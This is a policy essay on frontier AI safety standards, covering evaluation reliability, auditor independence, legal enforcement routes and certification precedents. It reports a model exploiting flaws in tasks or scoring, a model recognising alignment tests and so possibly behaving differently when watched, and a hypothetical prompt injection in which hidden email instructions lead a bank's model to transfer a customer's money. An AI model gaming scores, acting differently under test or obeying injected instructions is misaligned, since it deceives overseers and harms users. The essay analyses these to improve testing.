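Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the discipline of the standards with the specific measures in the frameworks. This is sensible, but it would not produce a failure rate like aviation's, because aircraft engineers can draw on decades of data on parts and accidents, and nobody has comparable data on AI-assisted attacks. For now, a standard could at least require each developer to explain why it thinks a model below its threshold is safe enough.

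### Why one model gets several scores

Even a clear threshold requires a trustworthy score, and a model's score depends on its harness, the software that gives it tools, tracks its progress and lets it retry after a mistake. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better in simulated cyberattacks when the harness condensed earlier work to keep the important parts in view. A simpler harness would have made the model look less dangerous than it was.

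Test results also depend on how many tokens the model can use. In the AI Security Institute's cyber tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and scores were still rising at the highest budget. These scores are only a lower bound on what the model can do, so tests under a standard that fixed the budget at 10 million tokens would underestimate what a better-funded attacker could achieve.

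A low success rate can also be misleading. If an attack works 2% of the time and each attempt costs $200, an attacker will spend an average of $10,000 per success. A criterion that passed any model with a success rate below 5% would pass this one, even though many criminals could afford the attack. OpenAI sensibly suggests reporting the expected cost per success alongside the rate.

Other errors make a model look more capable than it is. METR estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete software tasks that take a person about 13 hours. When its staff reviewed the successes, they found that the model had sometimes exploited a flaw in the task or the scoring. Without those cases, the estimate fell to about six hours. This kind of error could cause a safe model to fail a test of dangerous capabilities, and a dangerous model could pass if the harness is weak.

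The hardest problem is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, gave GPT-5.5 reasons to think that high scores might block its release or lead its developers to remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly, so it did not seem to be underperforming on purpose. But in 52% of these samples, its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, while none of the comparison samples did. Its good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of how it would act when it did not suspect a test.

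OpenAI has an interest in how people test its models, but these examples mostly come from outside evaluators, and several are unflattering to OpenAI.

### What evaluators should disclose

No single set-up is right for every purpose, so recent guidance concentrates on making evaluators report what they did. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), published in January, is a voluntary draft guide for developers, buyers and outside evaluators. OpenAI then published its playbook. In July, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) built on the NIST guide. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the EU. The table combines the main items from the network's guide and OpenAI's playbook.

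| What to report | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The claim | Comparing two models fairly takes a fixed set-up, but finding the most a model can do takes the best set-up available |
| The system: version, provider, reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards | Two providers can run the same model with different abilities |
| The budget: tokens, attempts, time and cost | The score may still have been rising when the money ran out |
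| The settings tried, including those discarded | Others can judge whether the test was fair |
| The margin of error | A small test cannot support a precise verdict |
| Checks for cheating, refusals, leaked questions and awareness of the test | Any of these can distort the score |

The network's guide also warns against tuning prompts on the questions that will produce the final score, which it calls one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests using a few questions for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and the remaining 20–30% for the final test. This is good practice, but when questions are scarce it leaves too few for a precise final score. With 100 questions, the final test might have 25, and if a model got half of them right, its score would have a 95% margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Someone certifying the model against a limit of 60% could not tell whether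 its true score was above or below the limit.

NIST's draft also calls for confidence intervals and cautious claims, according to Kristen Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026). In separate work on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks, NIST showed that a statistical model of the results can estimate uncertainty more efficiently and identify the hardest questions. That would help evaluators learn more from small tests, but it cannot correct for an AI model that behaves differently when it detects signs of a test.

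The official guides leave out much of what a frontier safety standard would need. The International Network's guide covers automated tests of what models can do. It excludes attacks on safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people, and tests of how a model tends to behave, and it leaves most of the detail on AI agents to other sources. It would not cover the cyberattack requirement above or the earlier experiment with novices in a laboratory. OpenAI's list covers safeguards and agents, but it is one developer's recommendation.

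For chemical and biological risks, McCaslin and colleagues' *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) provides a checklist for the reports that developers publish with new models. Its designers wanted independent reviewers of the same report to reach similar conclusions, and they tried to ensure that uninformative text could not meet the standard. A developer may withhold a dangerous detail if it states that it shared the detail with an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party vouches for it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the checklist with three developers' reports that predated it, partly to learn which items would be hard to follow.

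Full disclosure lets readers judge the evidence but does not determine how much risk is acceptable. A developer could follow all of these guides when reporting on a dangerous model.

### How much a pass is worth

In a hypothetical group of 100 AI systems, 10 are unsafe. A test catches 70% of the unsafe systems and wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. Three unsafe systems and 81 safe ones pass, so 3 of the 84 certified systems are unsafe.

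Now suppose that developers learn to do well on the test without making their systems safer, and the test catches only 20% of the unsafe ones. Eight unsafe systems then pass, along with the same 81 safe ones.

| | No test | Working test | Gamed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe systems on sale | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Safe systems on sale | 90 | 81 | 81 |
| Unsafe share | 10% | 3.6% | 9.0% |

The working test removes most of the danger, but 9 of the 16 systems it fails are safe. The gamed test also fails 9 safe systems and removes hardly any of the danger, yet buyers would see the same certificate in both cases.

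A gamed test can even do net harm if buyers trust it. If ten unsafe systems would each have 1,000 customers without a test, 10,000 people would use an unsafe system. If a certificate raises that to 1,500 customers for each system that passes, and those that fail leave the market, 12,000 people would use an unsafe system under the gamed test, which passes eight of the ten, compared with 4,500 under the working test, which passes three.

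Economists call this problem Goodhart's law: a score becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that NIST applied the idea to AI in a draft evaluation framework, which NIST (2026) announced in August. Held-out tests make gaming harder, and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST is running some of its own on blind data. A standards body could also check certified systems after release and publish the share that turned out to be unsafe. If that share approached 10% in the example, buyers would know that certification was no longer much evidence of safety.

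### When certified sites were less trustworthy

This happened with website certificates. TRUSTe issued privacy seals to sites that paid a fee and met its rules. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared lists of certified sites with data from SiteAdvisor, whose software visited websites, signed up for their emails and installed their downloads to look for spam and spyware.

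| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

Edelman found that sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference remained after he controlled for popularity and type of site, and when he compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms.

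A certificate is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites are. Even a test that catches some bad applicants can fail to ensure this if bad applicants are more likely to apply. In the example above, suppose that all 10 unsafe developers sought a certificate under the gamed test but only 40 of the 90 safe ones did. Eight unsafe and 36 safe systems would pass. A buyer would then be safer choosing an uncertified system, because 18% of certified systems would be unsafe, compared with under 4% of the rest.

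TRUSTe (2006) disputed the study, saying that 12% of applicants did not earn a seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. That may be true, and the seal may have improved some bad sites, which Edelman's comparison could not show. Such improvements would not help a consumer who took the seal to mean that a site was safer than others. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for things TRUSTe's seal did not cover, such as spyware. Edelman replied that users read the seal as a general sign of good conduct. Edelman disclosed a seat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

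A later US Federal Trade Commission case supports the criticism of TRUSTe. The FTC alleged that between 2006 and 2013 the company skipped more than 1,000 of the annual checks it had promised. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle (FTC, 2015).

BBBOnLine investigated applicants more thoroughly, and its certified sites looked better than average. But with only three bad sites, the difference was not statistically significant. Among sites with forms or downloads, the certified ones looked worse, though that difference was not significant either. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates, had a backlog of applicants and later closed the programme to new applicants. An AI certifier would face the same pressure, since thorough checks require scarce experts and developers want to release on schedule.

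Testing can help even when nobody issues a certificate. OpenAI reports that work with the American and British government institutes on frontier capabilities and biological safeguards led to concrete improvements in its systems. A company has much to gain from learning privately about a problem it can fix before release, whereas a certificate is most useful to companies that have no other way to earn customers' trust.

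### Passing evidence down the supply chain

Most companies that use frontier AI build on somebody else's model. If 500 companies each spent $100,000 testing the same model, they would pay $50 million for largely the same information. The Appia Foundation wants to avoid this by letting evidence pass down the supply chain. Under the plan the Linux Foundation announced, a model developer shows that it conforms with the relevant parts of Appia's specifications and gives its customers the technical evidence. Each customer then evaluates only what is relevant to its own role, component and legal situation.

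The plan would be particularly useful to small companies, which could not afford to test a frontier model and might lack the access to do so. It could also help insurers. The head of Armilla AI, the insurer among Appia's members, argues that credible shared criteria would let underwriters price AI risks. Insurers have good reason to want accurate evidence about losses they cover, but less reason to care about a catastrophe too large for anyone to insure.

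Compliance testing works best for facts that do not depend on how the customer uses the model, such as how the developer protects the weights. Safety often depends on that use. Suppose a bank connects a model to its customers' email and lets it make payments. The developer has sound evidence that the model refuses to help with fraud in a chat window. A criminal then sends a customer an email containing hidden instructions, and the model follows them and transfers the money. The developer's evidence was correct, but nobody had tested the model with access to both email and payments.

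Brundage and colleagues point out that safe components can make an unsafe system. A modular standard could make this problem worse if the developer checks the model, the bank checks its payment software, and neither is responsible for how the model and the software interact. Appia would need to require a test of the assembled system and specify who runs it.

An accurate audit can also become misleading within days or weeks, because a developer may change a filter, add a tool or send some requests to a different model without changing the product's name. Brundage and colleagues recommend that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and expire automatically when those conditions no longer apply. Appia could adopt this by attaching a record of the tested configuration to the evidence and requiring developers to notify customers of changes. Otherwise, 500 companies could rely on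 the same outdated test, and a mistake in it would affect them all.

### Who chooses and pays the assessor

TRUSTe earned money from a site only if it certified it. Many private AI assessors will have a similar incentive to approve the companies they assess, because those companies can hire someone else next year.

Under the White House accord, six companies are due to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who may do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with very different audits. An auditor might assess safeguards it had helped to design, or accept a scope so narrow that it excluded the main risks.

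Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from rules that favoured accredited firms. The article discloses this. Its criticism of the accord is still reasonable, because the definition is missing regardless of who points it out. Its proposals for minimum qualifications and accreditation call for more caution, since they could raise standards but also keep out small research groups that know more about frontier models. *Frontier AI Auditing* also has several contributors who work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI, and who may benefit from more demand for audits.

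Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much an auditor could see. At the first level, an auditor spends weeks or a few months on one system, mostly with the access a customer has, plus some internal information. The second level covers more of the company and adds extensive documents, interviews and the ability to remove safeguards. Audits at these two levels can catch mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception. The third and fourth levels, which are not yet feasible, would involve continuous oversight and much deeper access. If a certificate did not state its level, readers could mistake a few weeks of testing for a thorough investigation.

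They also want auditors to disclose financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and the industry, and work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. A separate body, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, would check the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Congress created that board in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies.

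Independence also depends on who chooses the method. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, uses "third-party assessment" for both outsiders applying their own methods and outsiders adding expertise to a developer's internal testing. The second kind can improve a developer's work but is weak evidence for anyone who distrusts the developer. In its playbook, OpenAI advises evaluators on how to get the best performance from its models and asks them to run at least a baseline in Codex, its coding tool. Evaluators need this help to avoid underestimating a model, but they should remain free to try methods the developer did not suggest.

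The best evidence on auditor payment comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when true emissions exceeded it. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid them from a central fund, and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

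Frontier developers could pay into a similar fund, and a government agency or independent trustee could assign the assessors. Repeating the measurements would be harder than it is for a chimney's emissions, which a second inspector can measure in a day. A serious test of a frontier model may take weeks, and few teams can do it. The trustee could instead give a second team the logs from a random sample of assessments, pay it to look for unsupported conclusions, and order a complete retest only where it found a serious problem.

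## How a voluntary standard comes to bind developers

A voluntary standard binds a developer only when a law, a court or a contract attaches a consequence to not meeting it. Standards bodies cannot punish anyone, and an assessor can refuse to certify a model but cannot stop its developer from releasing it.

| Route | What makes the standard matter | Who enforces it | What a breach can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
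| EU AI Act | The Commission cites it in the Official Journal | National authorities, or the Commission for general-purpose models | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | The developer writes it into its own published framework | The state attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Government purchasing | An agency puts it in a contract | The agency, and the Justice Department if the company lied | The contract, and up to three times the government's loss plus penalties |
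| Negligence law | Somebody is harmed and sues | Courts | Damages, usually with no fixed limit |
| Insurance and private contracts | An insurer or customer demands it | The insurer or customer | Insurance cover, business or damages |
| White House accord | Six companies promise to write their own | Nobody | No set penalty |

### Presumption of conformity

A provider can ignore a harmonised standard without breaking the EU's AI Act, as long as it meets the Act's own requirements, which can be as loose as an "appropriate" level of accuracy. But if it follows a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, Article 40 requires authorities to presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission explains that public authorities must then prove that the provider does not comply.

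Suppose two companies sell software that ranks job applicants. One follows EN 18286, the quality management standard, and the other designs its own quality management system. If a regulator questions both, the first can point to an annex that matches the standard's clauses to the EU AI Act's requirements, and the regulator has to show what is wrong. The second has to demonstrate for itself that its system meets each requirement. Most lawyers would therefore recommend the standard, even though the second company's system may be better.

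The advantage is larger for some biometric systems, because a provider that fully applies harmonised standards may assess its own system, while one that does not must hire an outside body. Despite the presumption of conformity, a regulator can still show that a system breaks the Act, even if the fault lies in the standard. The Commission can also withdraw a standard's citation after an objection from a member state or the European Parliament.

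Article 40 also covers general-purpose models, but their developers have no standards to follow yet, only the Code of Practice, which carries no presumption of conformity. A developer that does not follow the Code has to show the Commission that its alternative is adequate, so developers have a similar incentive to follow the Code, though a weaker one than a standard would create.

Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if it has asked the standards bodies for a standard and they have refused, missed the deadline, or produced one that does not fit the request or does too little for fundamental rights. It cannot do so if it expects to cite a suitable standard within a reasonable time. Common specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, and a provider that departs from them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

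When the standards for high-risk systems ran late, legislators postponed the law rather than fall back on common specifications. The fallback is still useful because it makes stalling a committee less likely to work as a way to avoid a rule. Common specifications would also be free to read, as part of an EU legal act, but outsiders would have less say in drafting them than in an open committee.

### California's standards clause

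California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) takes a less direct approach. Its main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that describes, among other things, how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

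SB 53 does not name a standard or require a developer to adopt one. A developer could apparently write in its framework that it had considered ISO/IEC 42001 and found it unsuitable. But the law requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, so if a developer writes that it will follow ISO/IEC 42001 and then does not, the attorney general can sue.

Holding developers to their own published frameworks rewards vague promises. A developer takes on more legal risk by promising to meet every clause of a standard than by promising to be "informed by" it, because the vaguer promise is hard to break. A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, though outsiders can then compare the two versions and ask why it dropped a standard.

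Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that a company could identify a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use and have no duty under SB 53 to reduce it. This is largely right. The state can enforce a safeguard that a developer promises in its framework, but the developer decides what to promise, so a careful company ends up with more legal duties than a careless one.

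The penalty is also small. The hypothetical laboratory with $40 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in about 13 minutes. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For a model that cost $500 million to train, the caps would have been $50 million and $150 million. The governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024.

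Supporters see light regulation as an advantage. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that relying on existing standards keeps rules consistent between jurisdictions and allows experimentation while the field lacks agreed standards on dangerous behaviour. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy and notes that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

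One provision of California's SB 53 gives outside documents direct legal force. The state's emergency services office can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are at least as strict as the state's. A developer may then choose to follow that document instead of the state's rules. If it makes that choice and fails to comply with the document, it breaks state law, even if the document is federal guidance that isn't otherwise binding.

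California has since moved towards writing standards itself. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a bill, then still under amendment, that would create a state commission to set minimum standards for complying with state law and advanced standards for safer systems. The commission would publish both free online and review them every year, and independent experts could submit advanced standards for it to consider. Failing to meet a standard would not by itself make a company liable.

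The California Chamber of Commerce replied that seven commissioners could not know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other use of AI. It also feared that standards described as voluntary would become benchmarks in practice without the safeguards that usually apply to making regulations. The second complaint is fair, and the committee suggested tying adoption of the standards to the state's normal rulemaking procedure.

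Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, along with a bill to register AI auditors. In November his administration published recommendations for going further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises them. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout development, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. None of these recommendations is law yet. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work on them with the legislature from January.

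### Government as a customer

A government can impose a standard on its suppliers without passing a law. The Pentagon, for example, requires many contractors to follow SP 800-171, a free NIST publication on protecting sensitive data. In 2022 the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle a former employee's claim that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity requirements in federal contracts. The employee sued under the False Claims Act, which lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered.

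That law could make an AI safety standard expensive to ignore. If a developer falsely certified that it protected its model weights to a required level, an employee who knew the certification was false would have a financial reason to report it.

Agencies can also change purchasing rules quickly, so a new administration can easily use them for other ends. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* describes a 2025 order requiring federal agencies to buy only language models that prioritise accuracy, objectivity and "ideological neutrality". A supplier can test accuracy, but people disagree about what counts as neutral, so the official who judges it has considerable discretion.

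The largest developers could also afford to lose government business. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded four AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each. A $200 million contract would be 0.5% of one year's revenue for the hypothetical large laboratory. A purchasing rule may also cover only the version that the government buys, leaving the public with a different one.

### Negligence and the tugboats' radios

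Someone harmed by a developer's carelessness can sue for negligence. A published standard helps the court decide whether the developer took reasonable care.

The leading American case on industry custom is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs were towing barges of coal up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their captains missed forecasts that would have sent them to shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

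In 1947 Hand expressed reasonable care as a comparison. A defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a $2 million test would cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from 2% to 1%. The test would reduce the expected loss by $10 million. A developer that skipped it could be negligent even if its rivals also skipped it and no standard required it.

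Whether a developer followed a standard helps show whether it took reasonable care, but does not settle the case. Developers therefore have a reason to follow a good standard and some reason to do more than a weak one requires.

A standards body may itself be liable. In 1984 a patient in New Jersey contracted HIV from a blood transfusion. No direct test for the virus was available, but blood banks could have screened out some risky donations with a hepatitis test, which the American Association of Blood Banks had advised against using. In 1996 the state's Supreme Court upheld a verdict that the association was partly responsible. Other American courts have often refused to hold standards bodies liable, so it is unclear whether Appia or SAFA, the two new industry bodies, would be liable.

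Negligence law works poorly for the worst risks from AI. It usually applies only after the harm, and the victim has to show that the developer's carelessness caused it. If a criminal used the model to cause the harm, the developer can argue that the criminal alone was responsible. A company also cannot pay more than it has, so the threat of damages stops growing once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt it.

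### Protection for certified developers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes using protection from this liability as an incentive. The government would authorise and oversee several private bodies, which developers could choose to join. If a body confirmed that a developer met a heightened standard of care, the developer would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance.

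Unlike most safety standards, Ball's proposal gives companies a strong reason to volunteer. He thinks a conventional regulator would adapt too slowly. He would also apply the scheme to whole companies rather than individual models, because models change almost weekly and today's definition of a frontier model will soon cover ordinary ones.

The main objection is that protection removes the reason to do more than the certificate requires. In the example above, the $2 million test was worthwhile because it reduced expected damages by $10 million. If the accident involved misuse by a customer, a certified developer would save nothing in damages by running the test. All the certified developers could neglect a worthwhile precaution, as the tug owners had, and a court could not make them pay, so their victims would bear the loss.

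If certifiers competed, a developer would be tempted to choose the most lenient one. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, and the legal protection it offers developers does not cover every kind of claim. But misuse is hard to separate from a developer's own failings. If a criminal gets past a badly designed filter, the criminal and the developer have both contributed to the harm.

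A better approach would copy the European presumption. Courts could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved that it had ignored a cheap precaution or hidden a known fault. Certified developers would get more legal certainty but would still have a reason to look for dangers that the standard missed.

California considered something similar in SB 813, which began in 2025 with a legal defence for certified developers. Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill. The version before the Assembly committee in July 2026 no longer contained the defence.

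### Insurers and customers

An insurer can make a standard a condition of cover and refuse to pay if the customer lied about meeting it. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel an electronics manufacturer's cyber insurance policy, alleging that the manufacturer had said it required a second proof of identity at login when it mostly did not. The manufacturer, which had already suffered a ransomware attack, agreed to cancel the policy and so lost its cover for that attack.

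Insurers may also decline to cover AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. These exclusions put pressure on companies that use AI but give them no guidance on making it safer. Insurers can use policy conditions to improve companies' conduct only if they offer cover.

Private contracts can spread a standard as widely as a law. Shops that accept payment cards have to follow the card industry's data security standard because their banks' contracts require it, and a shop that refuses can lose the ability to take cards. A few card networks can impose this because shops have almost no alternative. Frontier developers have more bargaining power than shops, since customers that want the best model have few suppliers to choose from. The companies that sell developers chips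 and computing power have more leverage than those customers, but some of them also invest in the developers or compete with them.

### The White House accord

The US government chose a much weaker instrument in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

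The companies made four commitments:

- Set internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop it from hacking other systems.
- Have an internal team check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls.
- Have an independent committee of the board oversee all this work.

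The accord had no deadlines, so in December the companies agreed on some with a White House task force. According to Stan, they promised to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. Stan lists SpaceX instead of xAI; both are Elon Musk's companies.

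These minimum standards are internal, so each company can write its own. One could require a month of testing before release and another a day, and both would keep their promise. The companies also have no duty to publish their standards. The accord sets no date by which the outside audit must finish and no penalty for missing a deadline.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called it only "a start". In June he had argued for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders and for blocking the release of models that fail (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection).

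The accord might still gain some legal force indirectly. If a company writes its new internal standards into its SB 53 framework, California can enforce them. If all six companies adopt the same precaution, a person harmed by a developer that lacks it can cite their shared practice as evidence of industry custom. A company that falsely advertised its compliance could face a claim for deceiving customers. All of this depends on companies making specific, public promises, which the accord does not require. It does allow for the measures to be turned into laws or regulations later.

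### Across borders

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade also gives international standards influence by requiring members to base their technical regulations on relevant ones, except where a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate goal. If a regulation follows a relevant international standard for a purpose like safety, other members must presume that it does not restrict trade unnecessarily, though they can try to prove otherwise.

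Governments have lost cases under this rule. The EU once allowed only one species of fish to be sold as sardines, although an international food standard allowed others under a qualified name, such as "Pacific sardines". Peru complained, and in 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the EU.

The drafting process can also determine whether a text counts as an international standard. In a 2012 dispute over tuna labels, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body held that a definition of "dolphin-safe" did not qualify because countries could join the group that wrote it only by invitation. By that reasoning, a standard written by three American AI companies would not qualify, however good it was.

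The trade rule, however, is a weak way to govern frontier AI. It binds governments, not developers, and only another government can bring a case. A losing government can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019. The agreement covers goods, so it may not apply to a model that customers use over the internet. A weak international standard could also do harm, because a government that wanted a stricter rule might have to justify the difference.

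Peter Cihon made the fullest early case for international AI standards in *Standards for AI Governance* (2019), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He argued that they could spread good safety practices through markets, trade rules and multinational companies, and could help rival developers and states trust one another. He pointed out that standards bodies had already spread cybersecurity practices to nearly 160 countries. He did not think market forces alone would produce the right AI standards, and he urged researchers and leading laboratories to take part in setting them and to turn their own safety practices into standards.

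The cybersecurity example shows that a standard can spread, but companies had their own reasons to protect their data. For rules that mainly protect other people, Cihon's mechanism works only if governments or large customers demand the standard.

There may also be too many standards for any one to spread easily. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, cite a dataset of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards and find that companies are unsure which to follow. They want countries to build the same standards into their regulations, partly to stop multinational companies from seeking out the countries with the easiest rules. Google's charitable arm paid for the report. Google would benefit from having fewer sets of rules to follow, as would small exporters.

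Rivalry between the United States and China is a harder obstacle. The two countries have worked together in the AI committee of ISO and IEC, which has an American secretariat and held its first meeting in Beijing in 2018. In 2019, the US government restricted exports to the Chinese company Huawei, and American companies feared that discussing technology with Huawei's engineers in a standards meeting could break the law. The IEEE barred Huawei's employees from reviewing papers, then lifted the ban within a week. In 2020, the Commerce Department changed the rules to let American companies share certain technology with Huawei for standards work, and it widened the exemption in 2022.

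US export controls generally do not cover published information, so American and Chinese engineers can discuss a public draft more safely than a confidential one. A shared test of dangerous capabilities, however, may require giving foreign evaluators access to a model or to hazardous questions. The June 2026 controls that led Anthropic to switch off two models showed how suddenly the US government can prohibit such access. China and the United States could more easily agree on a definition of a serious incident or a format for reporting one, since neither would have to reveal how its best models work.

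### Who should make the political choices

Giving a standard legal force also gives the people who write it some of the power of legislators. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius raised this objection in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), arguing that standards bodies would do much of the Act's real rule-making. The Act requires companies to reduce risks to an acceptable level. A committee that defines "acceptable" decides how much risk the public must live with, and voters cannot remove its members.

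American courts have set some limits on the government's power to let private bodies make binding rules. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners' representatives set working hours for their competitors. In 2025 the Court upheld a telecommunications fund for which a private company calculates the charges, because a federal agency makes the final decision. A private body may therefore advise the government, as long as an official can reject its advice.

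Legislators arguably control the process already, because they choose to rely on standards and can stop. A US federal regulation also incorporates a particular edition of a standard, so a committee cannot change the law by revising the standard. But until the agency updates the regulation, it keeps referring to the old edition, including any test that developers have learned to game.

Dividing the work is more practical. In the earlier example of novices and biological weapons, a legislature or public agency would decide that a model may raise the novices' success rate by no more than ten percentage points. That limit is a political choice, so people who answer to the public would make it. A committee of people who understand the measurement would design the test.

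The division is incomplete, because whoever designs the test can make the limit easier to meet. If the committee picked a task at which almost every novice fails even with help, nearly any model would stay under the ten-point limit. The agency therefore has to approve the test as well as the limit, and publish its reasons.

The alternative to a committee, under SB 53 and the White House accord, is that each developer decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. An open committee is less accountable than a legislature but more accountable than a developer deciding alone, because outsiders can at least read the draft and object. The committee's weaker accountability is therefore a good reason to keep the final decision in public hands, as Article 41 allows, rather than leave it with the companies.

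## Why some internet standards changed behaviour and others did not

Most internet standards have no law behind them, yet a few have changed what almost every company does. In 2015, fewer than half of the pages people opened in Google Chrome were encrypted. Five years later, nearly all were. By contrast, network operators have had a replacement for the internet's addressing system since 1995, but only about half of Google's users can use it.

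### A breach that nobody could measure

Certificate Transparency, a system of public records about website certificates, is the closest precedent for holding AI developers to account. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, which are signed statements that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular website. Each browser has a list of authorities whose certificates it accepts. In 2011 almost any authority on the list could issue a certificate for any website, so one careless authority put every site at risk.

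The careless company was DigiNotar, in the Netherlands. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs what happened. An intruder entered DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011 and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about and hired a security firm. By the end of July it thought the problem was under control. According to *Operation Black Tulip*, a note from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, DigiNotar did not promptly tell its customers or the government.

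On 28 August somebody published a false certificate for Google's sites. DigiNotar had missed it, and attackers had been using it for weeks to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 people, almost all in Iran. Chrome could detect it only because Google had built in a list of the authorities allowed to issue certificates for Google's sites. Most websites did not have this protection.

The investigators found 531 false certificates but could not rule out more, because the intruder had tampered with DigiNotar's logs, which the company kept on servers that the intruder controlled. Browser makers stopped trusting all of DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt.

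### How the public logs work

Three Google engineers proposed keeping the records where an authority could not alter them. Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, specified the system as follows:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a preliminary version to a public log. Issuing a wrongful preliminary version counts as seriously as issuing a wrongful certificate.
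2. The log immediately returns a signed timestamp, which commits its operator to adding the certificate within a fixed time.
3. The authority puts the timestamp in the finished certificate.
4. When someone visits the website, the browser looks for a valid timestamp and rejects the certificate if there isn't one.
5. The log's operator periodically adds the new entries and signs a single hash that summarises the whole log.
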